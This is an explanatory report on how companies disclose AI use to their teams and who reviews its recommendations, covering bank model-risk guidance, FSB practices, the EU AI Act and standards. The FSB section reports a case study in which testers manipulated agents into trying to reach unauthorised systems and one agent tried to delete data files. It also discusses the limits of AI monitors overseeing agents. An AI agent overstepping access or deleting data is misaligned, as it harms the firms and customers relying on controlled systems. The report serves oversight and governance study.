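# How companies tell their teams that AI is in use, and who reviews its recommendations

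## AI recommendations in a company: who needs to know and who checks

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) models to help decide which loans to grant, which insurance claims to pay, whom to interview, what to charge and where to spend. In many of these uses, the model produces an AI recommendation, which is a score, ranking, draft or proposed action for a person or process to act on. A company that uses such a model is its deployer, whether it built the model or bought it.

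Several groups inside a company that deploys AI depend on recommendations they did not produce and may not recognise as a model's work. For example, a manager who reads a list of suspicious claims may not know that software produced it. The company needs someone to tell these groups that a model is in use and someone to check its output.

### Recommendation or decision, model or use case

An automated decision takes effect without anyone's approval, while a recommendation leaves the last step to a person, who can accept, change or reject it. In practice, the difference depends on what that person does with the recommendation. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues that a process amounts to an automated one if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. The EDPS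 calls this "quasi-automation", a term it borrows from Wagner (2019).

The EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary, a British police force that in 2017 deployed a tool to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. This at most suggests that they deferred to it, since careful officers would also agree with an accurate tool most of the time. The EDPS still advises deployers to err on the side of caution and, where staff rely heavily on recommendations, to presume automation and oversee the system as if it ran alone.

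Some regulators apply the same legal standards whether AI makes a decision or only helps a person make it. The Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance, a US state regulator, does so in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), which covers decisions "made or supported" by AI. How strict an insurer's controls should be depends partly on how much people take part in the final decision, but the law still applies when a person signs off on it.

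A second distinction is between a model and a use case, which is one model applied to one purpose in one business process. A model that estimates the chance of fraud might sort claims for investigation and also help to decide which customers get a renewal discount. These are two use cases of the same model, and its errors put different people at risk in each. A company that approves "the model" once may never examine the second use. Even specialists don't always keep these terms distinct. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, "AI" can refer to a model, a system or a use case in guidelines that Singapore's financial regulator put out for consultation. ASIFMA (2026), an association of financial firms in Asia, asked the regulator to stop using the three terms interchangeably.

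Companies keep a model inventory, a register that lists each model and use case with its owner, purpose, risk rating and known limits. The model owner is the named person in the business who is accountable for the model's use and results.

### One claims model and the people around it

A hypothetical home insurer buys a model from a software vendor. For each claim, the model processes the form, the photographs and the customer's history, then outputs one of three suggestions: approve, reject, or hold for investigation. A claims reviewer sees the suggestion and decides. The head of claims is the model owner.

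The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), an EU supervisory body, reports in its *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) that EU insurers use AI in claims management, among other areas. They develop most systems themselves, though a high proportion have bought components or worked with vendors. They mostly keep a person overseeing the result.

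The product team designs the insurance policies and writes what customers read about them. It needs to know that a model influences claims outcomes and which kinds of claim the vendor tested it on. Suppose the team launches cover for electric-bike batteries, and the model, which has never processed such claims, marks most of them "hold". If the team doesn't know about the model, it mistakes the holds for a rise in fraud and raises the price.

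The project team, which connects the model to the claims system, has to know the model's intended use, how it handles a missing photograph, and when the vendor plans to change it. The team also decides what reviewers see. If the team labels the field only "Recommended action", a new reviewer may well mistake the suggestion for a colleague's opinion.

Claims reviewers need to know that the suggestion comes from a model, what information the model used and where it tends to fail. They also need permission to disagree, time to do so, and a way to pass doubtful cases to someone with more authority or expertise. Formal permission is not enough, as an example from the EDPS illustrates. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisors had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training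 and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

To set limits on the model's use, the risk team needs the vendor's test results, the insurer's own tests, override figures and complaints. In its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), EIOPA holds insurers responsible for the AI systems they use, including those from outside suppliers. If a vendor withholds details as its intellectual property, EIOPA suggests that insurers compensate with contract clauses, external audits or their own testing. The risk team has its best chance to demand these measures before the contract is signed, so it needs to know about the model by then.

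Internal audit needs a complete inventory of AI use cases and a record of each model recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the reasons for it. A use case missing from the inventory will probably be missing from the audit plan too. Without the reasons, auditors can see that a reviewer clicked "confirm" on every claim but cannot tell whether anyone read the file.

EIOPA expects board members to know how their organisation uses AI and what could go wrong, because they bear responsibility for its overall use. They do not need to understand individual claims. For example, the insurer's board might order claims handling to become 30% faster without knowing that the reviewers' time is the main safeguard against a wrong rejection. The head of claims might then meet the target by halving the time spent on each file, which would remove most of the check without anyone having decided to do so.

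EIOPA asks for explanations that fit the recipient. Auditors and authorities should get a comprehensive account of the system, while a customer who asks how the AI influenced a decision should get an answer in plain language.

### The three lines

Many companies divide such duties according to the three lines model, the best-known version of which comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. The first line is the business, which delivers products and services and manages the risks that come with them. The second line consists of risk and compliance staff who support, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which gives independent assurance on the work of both. The board sits above all three, delegates authority to management and answers to the company's stakeholders. On 8 July 2026 the IIA replaced its earlier paper with a new Statement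 of Position. Mims (2026) notes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is the same.

At the invented insurer, the product team, the project team, the head of claims and the claims reviewers all belong to the first line. The reviewers check the model, but they are in the first line because they work for the department that wants claims closed and share its manager and targets. The risk team forms the second line. That team, or specialists close to it, usually handles validation, which means testing whether the model works as intended for its stated use. Validators need enough independence from the developers to be objective. Bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

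The IIA counts the second line as part of management and therefore never fully independent of it. Internal audit is independent because it reports to the board and stays out of management decisions. If the insurer's chief auditor had helped choose the claims model, the audit team could not give independent assurance on it. The three lines are roles, so one person may have duties in both the first and the second. All three lines work at the same time.

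The three lines of defense model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88% overall and 96% among financial institutions. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. He attributes this partly to the difficulty of running controlled trials on whole organisations and partly to the many ways companies implement the model.

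Some critics whom Schuett reviews say that second-line staff often lack the skill or independence to challenge the business. Others warn that having several people in charge can create a false sense of security, because each may rely on the others. Another objection, which bears directly on who is told what, is that the second line may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

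### Reviewing an output, a model or a process

"Review" can mean three activities. A claims reviewer checks whether the suggestion on one claim is right. A validator checks whether the model is accurate and fair enough for its purpose. An auditor, or a model owner doing the job well, checks whether the whole process treats customers properly, which includes looking at the data, the reviewers' screens and workload, and the appeals.

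Checking outputs one at a time is a poor way to find faults in a model. In a hypothetical example, a model wrongly suggests rejecting 3% of valid claims in most districts and 6% in one. A reviewer who handles two valid claims a day from that district sees 100 in fifty working days, about six of them with wrong suggestions. The ordinary rate would produce about three, but six or more would still occur by chance roughly one time in twelve, so even a reviewer who catches every error has little reason to suspect a pattern. An analyst who pools the records of twenty such reviewers sees about 120 wrong suggestions in 2,000 claims where 60 would be normal, a gap too wide to be explained by chance.

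The analyst's count, however, depends on reviewers catching and recording the errors. If they accept every suggestion the model makes, the log contains no overrides and the model looks perfect. A sound test needs a sample of claims that experienced staff decide without seeing the model's suggestion.

Validation doesn't catch every error, because a model that performs well on average can still misread an individual photograph. A process can also fail even when the model is accurate and the reviewers do their jobs. If the insurer has nobody to investigate held claims, those claims are in effect rejected, but the customers get no rejection letter and so have no decision to appeal.

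For outputs, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes recording and analysing all overrides. For the system itself, the EDPS says that one needing frequent human intervention to work correctly is badly designed and should not be in production. For the process, the checklist includes sampling decision logs (for example, 10% of them), tracing failures to their root causes, and revising the oversight arrangements whenever the system changes, since an update can make the reviewers' training obsolete. The EDPS wrote the checklist as a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, and it contains no measurements of which controls work best.

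Reviewing outputs is also no substitute for testing the model. The EDPS warns that organisations that rely on people to catch errors may put off proper validation, and the errors of a flawed algorithm are often too subtle for even trained users to notice.

### Automation bias and the "human in the loop"

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A reviewer who sees "reject" first may look for reasons to reject and stop once they find one. Time pressure and the belief that the machine has more expertise make this worse. The EDPS cites an experiment published in 2023 in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of experience.

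Some decision-makers make the opposite error and reject a system's advice on principle, according to CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, which also notes that human intervention can make results worse. A company therefore learns little from the override rate alone. A low rate may mean that the model is accurate or that reviewers are inattentive, and a high rate may mean that the suggestions are bad or that staff are stubborn. To distinguish between these explanations, the company has to know the right answers, for instance by adding prepared errors to the review queue. The EDPS lists such exercises among its controls.

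Companies often answer worries about automation bias by pointing to a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines the phrase to cover people who give feedback, validate outputs, make decisions or label data. Under a definition that broad, the insurer could say it has a human in the loop because staff once labelled old claims as training data.

Under the narrower distinction in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the system decides by default and the person can step in to stop or change the result. At the insurer, a reviewer who must confirm each rejection before it goes out is in the loop. If rejections go out at six o'clock unless someone stops them, the reviewer is on the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic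 AI* (2026) describes a third arrangement, in which a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

Approving every case gives the most control but is the slowest option, and reviewers start to rubber-stamp cases when volume is heavy. Reviewing overall figures works at any volume but reveals harm to individuals late. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining types of review according to the stakes, so the insurer might require a person's approval only for large claims and vulnerable customers. Combining them matters more when the software is an agent that carries out a long series of actions, because nobody can approve each one.

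Having a person in the loop is little evidence that AI recommendations are checked well. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that a person who routinely approves every output provides no oversight. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare indiscriminate use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it implies safety without showing any. A better test is the four conditions that the EDPS takes from Sterz and colleagues: the overseer needs a means to intervene, enough information to judge the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. A claims reviewer whose bonus depends on closing files quickly may meet the first two conditions and fail the others.

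### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence can help show whether companies meet such conditions and whether meeting them helps. Written rules show what supervisors expect, but not how many companies comply. Companies' own accounts add detail about committees and job titles, but companies choose what to include and seldom report failures. Researchers can use formal models of incentives to prove that an arrangement will fail under stated assumptions, though real reviewers may not fit those assumptions.

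Experiments are the best way to establish cause, because researchers can give one group a recommendation and withhold it from another. But participants usually work for only an hour or so, on cases with known answers, and without a manager's targets or customer complaints to deal with. Regulators who inspect companies see real files and can question staff, though they rarely pick firms at random and often publish only general findings. Surveys can estimate how common a practice is if respondents know the answer and are willing to give it, which is doubtful for undisclosed use of AI. Inquiries and court cases can trace a single failure from the first design choice to the person it harmed, but they cannot give a failure rate, because errors that reviewers catch do not lead to inquiries.

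## What written rules ask companies to record, tell and review

The most detailed rules on how a company should review its own models come from bank supervision. US banks used statistical models to grant credit and estimate losses long before companies marketed such models as AI. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of using models. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017.

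On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They consider it most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models. *Visual memo*, a summary of the changes by the law firm Davis Polk, describes the new approach as more principles-based, which leaves more of the details to each bank. For example, SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, while SR 26-2 sets no interval.

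### How a bank rates a model's risk

The agencies use "model risk" to mean the potential for adverse financial consequences from models, including the results of decisions that rely on model output. For example, a bank might use a model to estimate the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default, and show a loan officer the estimate next to a suggestion to lend or decline.

Inherent risk comes from the model's assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. If the bank built the model on the records of salaried customers, the model's estimates for self-employed applicants carry more inherent risk. Exposure is how much the bank's business decisions depend on the model's output, which the bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, and rating it takes judgment. The agencies generally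 treat models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks as riskier than other models.

Exposure and purpose together determine a model's materiality. Its overall risk is its inherent risk considered in light of that materiality. The agencies give no formula, weights or cut-offs, so two banks may rate similar models differently. The agencies accept this because similar models can pose different risks at different banks.

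A model's materiality rating determines how much review it gets. If a model is considered immaterial, the bank may do no more than identify it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. More material models warrant more rigorous oversight. A rating that is too low can therefore remove most of the later checks.

Suppose the bank's marketing department starts using the default estimates to choose which customers to offer a credit card, a second use case for the same model. The agencies point out that even an accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misuses it. They advise a bank that extends a model beyond its original purpose to consider further analysis of the new use and to review the existing controls. That work depends on marketing telling the risk team about the new use.

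The agencies also want banks to assess risk across models. If a bank's lending, fraud and debt-collection models all draw on the same credit records, one error in those records can distort all three. An inventory that shows each model's data sources makes such dependencies easier to find.

The agencies list financial losses, errors in financial statements and poor financial or risk decisions, which mostly harm the bank. A creditworthy applicant whom the bank turns down may suffer a serious loss that barely affects a rating based on portfolio size. Fair-lending law separately covers part of that harm, but a company that copies the rating method for hiring or insurance claims would need to include the effect on people in its ratings.

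### Effective challenge

SR 26-2 calls for effective challenge throughout a model's life, from development to monitoring. The people who do it must have expertise, independence and standing.

A reviewer's challenge can be useless if the reviewer lacks expertise, independence or standing. A reviewer without expertise may not notice that the developers tested a loan model on the same customer data they used to build it. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the developers' manager may notice the problem but keep quiet. The head of lending may ignore even an excellent report if the reviewer has no standing.

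SR 11-7 similarly listed incentives, competence and influence. It linked incentives to arrangements such as separation from the developers, well-designed pay and a supportive corporate culture. SR 26-2 still warns about conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models, but the agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on how the bank organises its risk function.

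This allows a bank to use a qualified person from another department instead of creating a validation unit. It also makes weak challenge harder to detect, because an inspector can see a reporting line on a chart but has to study the files to judge how rigorous the challenge was. The most direct evidence of rigour would be a list of models that the bank changed, restricted or withdrew because of a challenge.

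A loan officer who rejects one suggestion is not providing effective challenge, because the model stays the same for the next applicant. The agencies still value users' feedback for improving the model during development and use, and note that business managers may question a model's methods or assumptions when it produces unexpected results. Managers can do this only if they know that a model produced the results.

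### Validation, outcomes analysis and monitoring

The first of the three components of validation under SR 26-2 is a check of conceptual soundness, in which validators examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. When validators cannot easily examine the theory behind the model, they may use measures of how it reaches its outputs or compare it with other models.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. If the loan model predicted 200 defaults among 5,000 loans but 260 borrowers defaulted, the validators would ask whether the economy had worsened, the customers had changed or the model was wrong. If the gaps are large or persistent, the bank may adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

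This method can miss errors when a model influences who gets a loan. The bank learns whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it turned down would have. A model that recommends declining good applicants can therefore look accurate on the loans the bank made. To find such errors, the bank needs other evidence, such as an independent review of declined applications or those applicants' later credit records.

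Ongoing monitoring tests whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers, data or markets change. SR 11-7 included overrides in this monitoring, treating them as a sign that a model might have limitations. It called on banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out. If overrides were frequent or consistently improved results, the model often needed revision. SR 26-2 has no such passage. Banks can still analyse overrides as part of monitoring, but the guidance no longer directs them to the one record that links reviewers' decisions to the model's performance.

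### Notice of an unvalidated model

Validation generally comes before a model's first use. The agencies allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need. In those cases, they advise the bank to pay more attention to the model's limitations when deciding whether to use it, to inform "relevant stakeholders" of those limitations, and to choose suitable controls, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring its performance more closely.

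In a useful notice about the loan model, the bank would tell loan officers that validation is incomplete, which applicants the developers did not test the model on, and when the validators expect to finish. The bank might also restrict the model to small loans until then. With only the notice, officers would have to compensate for unknown errors. They may assume the model is sound for small loans if the bank restricts it without a notice.

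SR 26-2 does not define the relevant stakeholders. They could include the product and project teams, but a bank could also satisfy the wording by informing a few managers. The older SR 11-7 was more specific about models that a bank could not fully validate before use. The bank was to document this and report it to users, senior management and other relevant parties.

This is the clearest duty in SR 26-2 to tell staff anything. The agencies also observe that even when a model has been rigorously validated, users of its output benefit from understanding and communicating its limitations. They do not specify a label on the screen, a message to teams that receive the output second-hand, or a notice when the model changes.

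### Inventories, internal audit and vendors

SR 26-2 describes keeping comprehensive information on models in use or under development as "common industry practice". An effective inventory holds enough information for the bank to understand its model risks individually and in total. Banks may record more or less depending on the complexity of their models.

The 2011 guidance had a much longer list, which included each model's purpose, actual or expected use, restrictions, inputs and outputs, the names of the people responsible for development and validation, and the dates of validation work. A product manager would need much of this information to find out whether a recommendation came from a model and whom to ask about it. If a bank drops these fields, its inventory could still be adequate for calculating total risk, but it would be less useful to staff as a directory.

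The agencies say sound governance identifies the people responsible for key activities, from development through monitoring. They also say documentation should help the bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions. Here "recommendations" means advice about the model, such as a validator's request for a new test, rather than the model's suggestions about customers.

Internal audit evaluates whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff follow its policies. It generally does not repeat the validation. An auditor of the loan model might check that validators tested it on self-employed applicants and that someone acted on their findings. SR 26-2 refers to cases where internal audit takes part in model risk management, so the agencies do not assume that it always does.

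A bank still needs to validate a model it buys, even if the vendor withholds code, data or methods. The agencies consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to monitor its results. If the bank customises the model, it should document, justify and evaluate the changes. In September 2026 the agencies and the credit union regulator proposed new guidance on third-party risk (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). They later gave the public more time to respond (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

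### What SR 26-2 leaves out

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that failing to comply with it will not in itself bring supervisory criticism. They can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. So an examiner could not criticise the bank merely for lacking an inventory, but could act if poor control of the loan model led to unsafe lending.

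In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a final rule on unsafe or unsound practices and on the formal notices supervisors use to require a bank to fix a problem. When it announced related changes, the OCC (2026) said the aim was to focus supervisory attention on the most significant risks. So a gap in a bank's records may attract less attention than a loss that results from it.

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks through a series of actions. The agencies call them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it would apply to the loan model but not to a chatbot that a loan officer asked to summarise the same application and suggest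 an answer.

Two American Banker articles interpret the exclusion differently. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says the exclusion leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left these tools out because they change too quickly for a fixed framework, and that banks still have to govern them. The guidance supports both readings, because a footnote directs banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to choose controls for anything the document doesn't cover, but gives no further detail.

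The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced that the agencies would soon request information on model risk and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have done so by early December 2026. Examiners had meanwhile begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, received a set of questions, documents and risk tiers from their umbrella group in September.

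The OCC (2026) filled part of the gap in the autumn with a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The document uses the US administration's new term for AI, "Super Intelligence". Its sixteen components include human controls, accountability, documentation, internal audit and independent challenge. Examiners may use it to tailor their work but should not treat AI as a separate category of risk.

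The OCC suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank gives it and the degree of human oversight, instead of by its technical sophistication. It says a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions, for example, could pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The rules-based agent might not count as a model under SR 26-2, so a bank that builds its inventory only from SR 26-2's definition of a model could omit some of its riskiest software.

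The OCC disclosed in a footnote that it had used AI to help prepare the framework and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved the content. A company might give its own staff a similar notice. The footnote does not identify the reviewer or describe what that person checked.

### The Financial Stability Board's 12 sound practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard setters. Its recommendations are not binding. It published a consultation draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. Unlike SR 26-2, the practices apply to generative and agentic AI and to all types of financial institution, including insurers.

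DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the final practices. Four concern the whole organisation: strategy and board oversight, accountability, risk management with adequate records, and the ability to adapt as the technology changes. The other eight apply over the life of an AI system and cover risk assessment, choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cybersecurity and outside suppliers. Large institutions and critical uses may need stronger measures than small firms and low-risk uses.

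The FSB's draft makes the board and senior management responsible for setting the overall approach to AI and overseeing it. Institutions should also define responsibilities throughout the organisation. For the hypothetical bank, that would mean naming who answers for the loan model, who tests it and who can suspend it. If the bank said only that "the business" was responsible, a worried loan officer would not know whom to call.

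The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) draft practice on risk management includes documentation, assessments and records of AI use. The law firm Skadden's guide to the draft, *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), lists a central AI inventory among the practical measures. Much of the FSB's advice concerns individual use cases, which institutions should assess at the outset and again later. A bank that uses a loan model in both lending and marketing would therefore assess each use separately.

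Practice 10 calls for human oversight that fits the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use case. The draft describes six models of oversight, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. For agents, the draft favours "human-in-command", in which people set limits on what agents may do and oversee them at a high level without approving each decision.

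AI agents can take too many steps for people to check them all. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps on each of 500 cases a day, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each step. Checking all 20,000 steps would take about 167 hours, or a full working day for 21 people. The FSB therefore expects that institutions with many agents will need other AI systems to monitor them and alert a human when an agent's performance or behaviour moves outside set limits. Institutions and individuals remain accountable even if machines do most of the monitoring.

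An AI monitor can only raise an alert about something its designers decided to measure, and it may share the agent's errors if both are built on the same underlying model. The company still needs someone to review the monitor, with the expertise to test it and the authority to switch the agent off.

The draft is more specific about agents that carry out financial transactions. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that firms should consider requiring a person's approval, or two authorisations, for transactions above certain thresholds. They should also consider limits on direct access to payment systems and keep audit trails of agents' transactions. A threshold for single payments may not be enough, because an agent with a $10,000 limit could make ten payments of $9,000 without a review unless the control also adds up related payments.

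The final version strengthened these recommendations. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and oversee higher-risk uses more intensively, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). With a trigger, review depends less on a busy employee noticing a problem, but the trigger works only if the agent cannot avoid it and the right person receives the request in time.

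The FSB also dropped the draft's recommendation to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison had some practical value because it encouraged firms to give each agent an identity, limited access rights and a responsible person. But managers might also have assumed that an agent would understand an instruction as a colleague would. The final text warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. DIGIT reports that in one FSB case study, testers at a large life insurer manipulated agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

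The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry group, broadly agreed with the FSB's account of benefits and risks but asked that the practices and case studies not become prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). This flexibility can leave employees uninformed, because none of the 12 practices is mainly about notifying them. A firm could adopt all 12 without deciding how a product manager learns that AI produced a recommendation.

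### The EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) is binding law and applies across industries. It places some duties on deployers and others on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own names. A company that builds a system for its own use can be both. The most relevant articles are Article 4 on AI literacy, Article 14 on human oversight by design, and Article 26 on the duties of deployers.

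The EU revised the Act after adopting it, so the wording and dates depend on the version. Under the 2024 text, Article 4 applied from 2 February 2025, and most duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26, were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. These would delay the high-risk duties for uses such as credit scoring and hiring until 2 December 2027 at the latest, and replace the literacy duty on companies with a duty on the Commission and member states to encourage literacy. The consolidated text, as amended in 2026, shows which of these changes took effect and in what form.

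As adopted in 2024, Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf have a sufficient level of AI literacy. The measures should take account of these people's knowledge and training, the context of use and the people the system affects. The article covers all AI systems, including low-risk ones, and does not require a certificate, test or particular job title.

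AI literacy is different from notice that AI is in use. A claims reviewer might complete a good course on automation bias and still not know that the "Recommended action" field on the screen comes from a model. An "AI-generated" label would identify the source but wouldn't help the reviewer judge when to distrust the recommendation. Article 4 addresses that judgment more directly than it addresses notice. It may also not cover a product manager who relies on summaries of a model's output but does not obviously operate or use the system.

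Articles 14 and 26 cover only high-risk systems. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, set prices or assess risk for life and health insurance, or help select job applicants and manage workers. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The hypothetical bank's loan model would count as high-risk if the bank operated in the EU. The home insurer's claims model probably would not, and neither would most models that recommend retail prices or company spending.

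A system can still be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow preparatory task and do not materially influence the decision. But a listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. A credit score evaluates a person's financial reliability, so a bank could hardly avoid the rules by calling the score a recommendation.

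Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider can build in some measures and leave others for the deployer to carry out. Depending on the circumstances, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its capabilities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
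- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

For the loan model, this might mean showing the officer the main factors behind an estimate, warning them when an applicant differs from the people in the training data, and providing a button to record an override. If the override were hidden behind three screens and a manager's password, officers could still disagree with the model, but doing so would be difficult. Officers who are aware of automation bias may also still be unable to resist it. The article gives designers a goal but doesn't establish which screens or warnings achieve it.

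Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. These terms resemble the conditions for effective challenge, but the article does not require the overseer to be independent. A loan officer whose manager rewards quick approvals could meet the requirement. Unlike a validator, who separately tests whether the model works, the overseer monitors the system in operation.

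Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. They must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. Companies may need to keep logs for longer than six months, because a customer might challenge a refusal a year later.

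Article 26 requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the workers who will be subject to a high-risk system before introducing it at the workplace. Deployers that use one of the listed high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about people must also tell those people that they are doing so. This would include loan applicants and job applicants.

The Act's duty to inform workers covers only those who are subject to the AI system. If a company uses AI to assign shifts or assess performance, it must notify the employees concerned. The duty does not cover loan officers at a bank that uses AI to assess customers, because they are users of the system. They should learn about the model through their training and their role as overseers. The Act has no general duty to tell a product, project or risk team that a colleague's recommendation came from a model.

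A company that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower ceilings for small companies. The Act sets no specific fine for a breach of Article 4.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

Two voluntary texts come closer to covering communication between teams. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to control its AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements.

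Under the standard, top management assigns responsibilities and authority for the management system and makes them known within the organisation. People who work under the organisation's control should know its AI policy and how they contribute to the system. The organisation also has to decide what to communicate about the management system, when, with whom and how. The standard's list of controls includes documentation for users, a way to report concerns, and plans for telling users about incidents. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission.

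These requirements make a company decide how to communicate, but they don't specify what it must decide. The insurer could require a label on every screen that shows a model's suggestion, or it could decide that an annual email is enough. A certificate shows that an auditor found that the management system met the standard, but not that a particular reviewer understood a particular recommendation.

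The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), organises its advice into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The advice under "govern" is to inventory AI systems, train staff, and document roles, responsibilities and lines of communication so that these are clear to individuals and teams throughout the organisation. It also includes distinguishing the roles of people who use a system from those of people who oversee it.

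Under "measure", the framework calls for regular assessments involving independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, which is similar to the independence condition in SR 26-2. Under "manage", it asks organisations to tell the relevant people, including affected communities, about incidents and errors. The framework comes closest to requiring that a project team know whom to contact about a model, but organisations choose which parts to adopt and nobody certifies the result.

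### The texts compared

The table below summarises the main provisions. The EU entries follow the 2024 text.

| Text | What the company records | Whom it tells | Who reviews | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 | Models in use or development, their risks, and responses to findings | "Relevant stakeholders", if use begins before validation ends | Experts with independence and standing; internal audit checks the process | No; non-compliance alone brings no supervisory criticism |
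| OCC, examiner framework | Purpose and permitted use of generative and agentic systems | Reporting and transparency form one component | People who monitor the system, independent challengers and internal audit | No; it supports examiners' judgment |
| Financial Stability Board, sound practices | AI use, risk assessments and responsibilities | No specific notice to staff among the 12 practices | People, in proportion to risk, with AI monitoring for some agents | No |
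| EU AI Act, Article 4 | No specific record | Staff and others who operate or use AI, through literacy measures | No specific reviewer | Yes in the 2024 text; check the 2026 amendments |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Automatic logs, for at least six months | Overseers, workers subject to the system, and people affected by listed uses | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Yes, for high-risk systems; check the amended start dates |
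| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, roles, system documentation and audit results | Staff and outside parties, as the organisation decides | Internal auditors and top management; outside auditors for certification | No, unless a contract requires it |
| NIST framework | AI systems, roles and lines of communication | Individuals and teams across the organisation; affected people after incidents | Independent assessors or experts other than front-line developers | No, unless a contract or another rule requires it |

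## What organisations publish about their own arrangements

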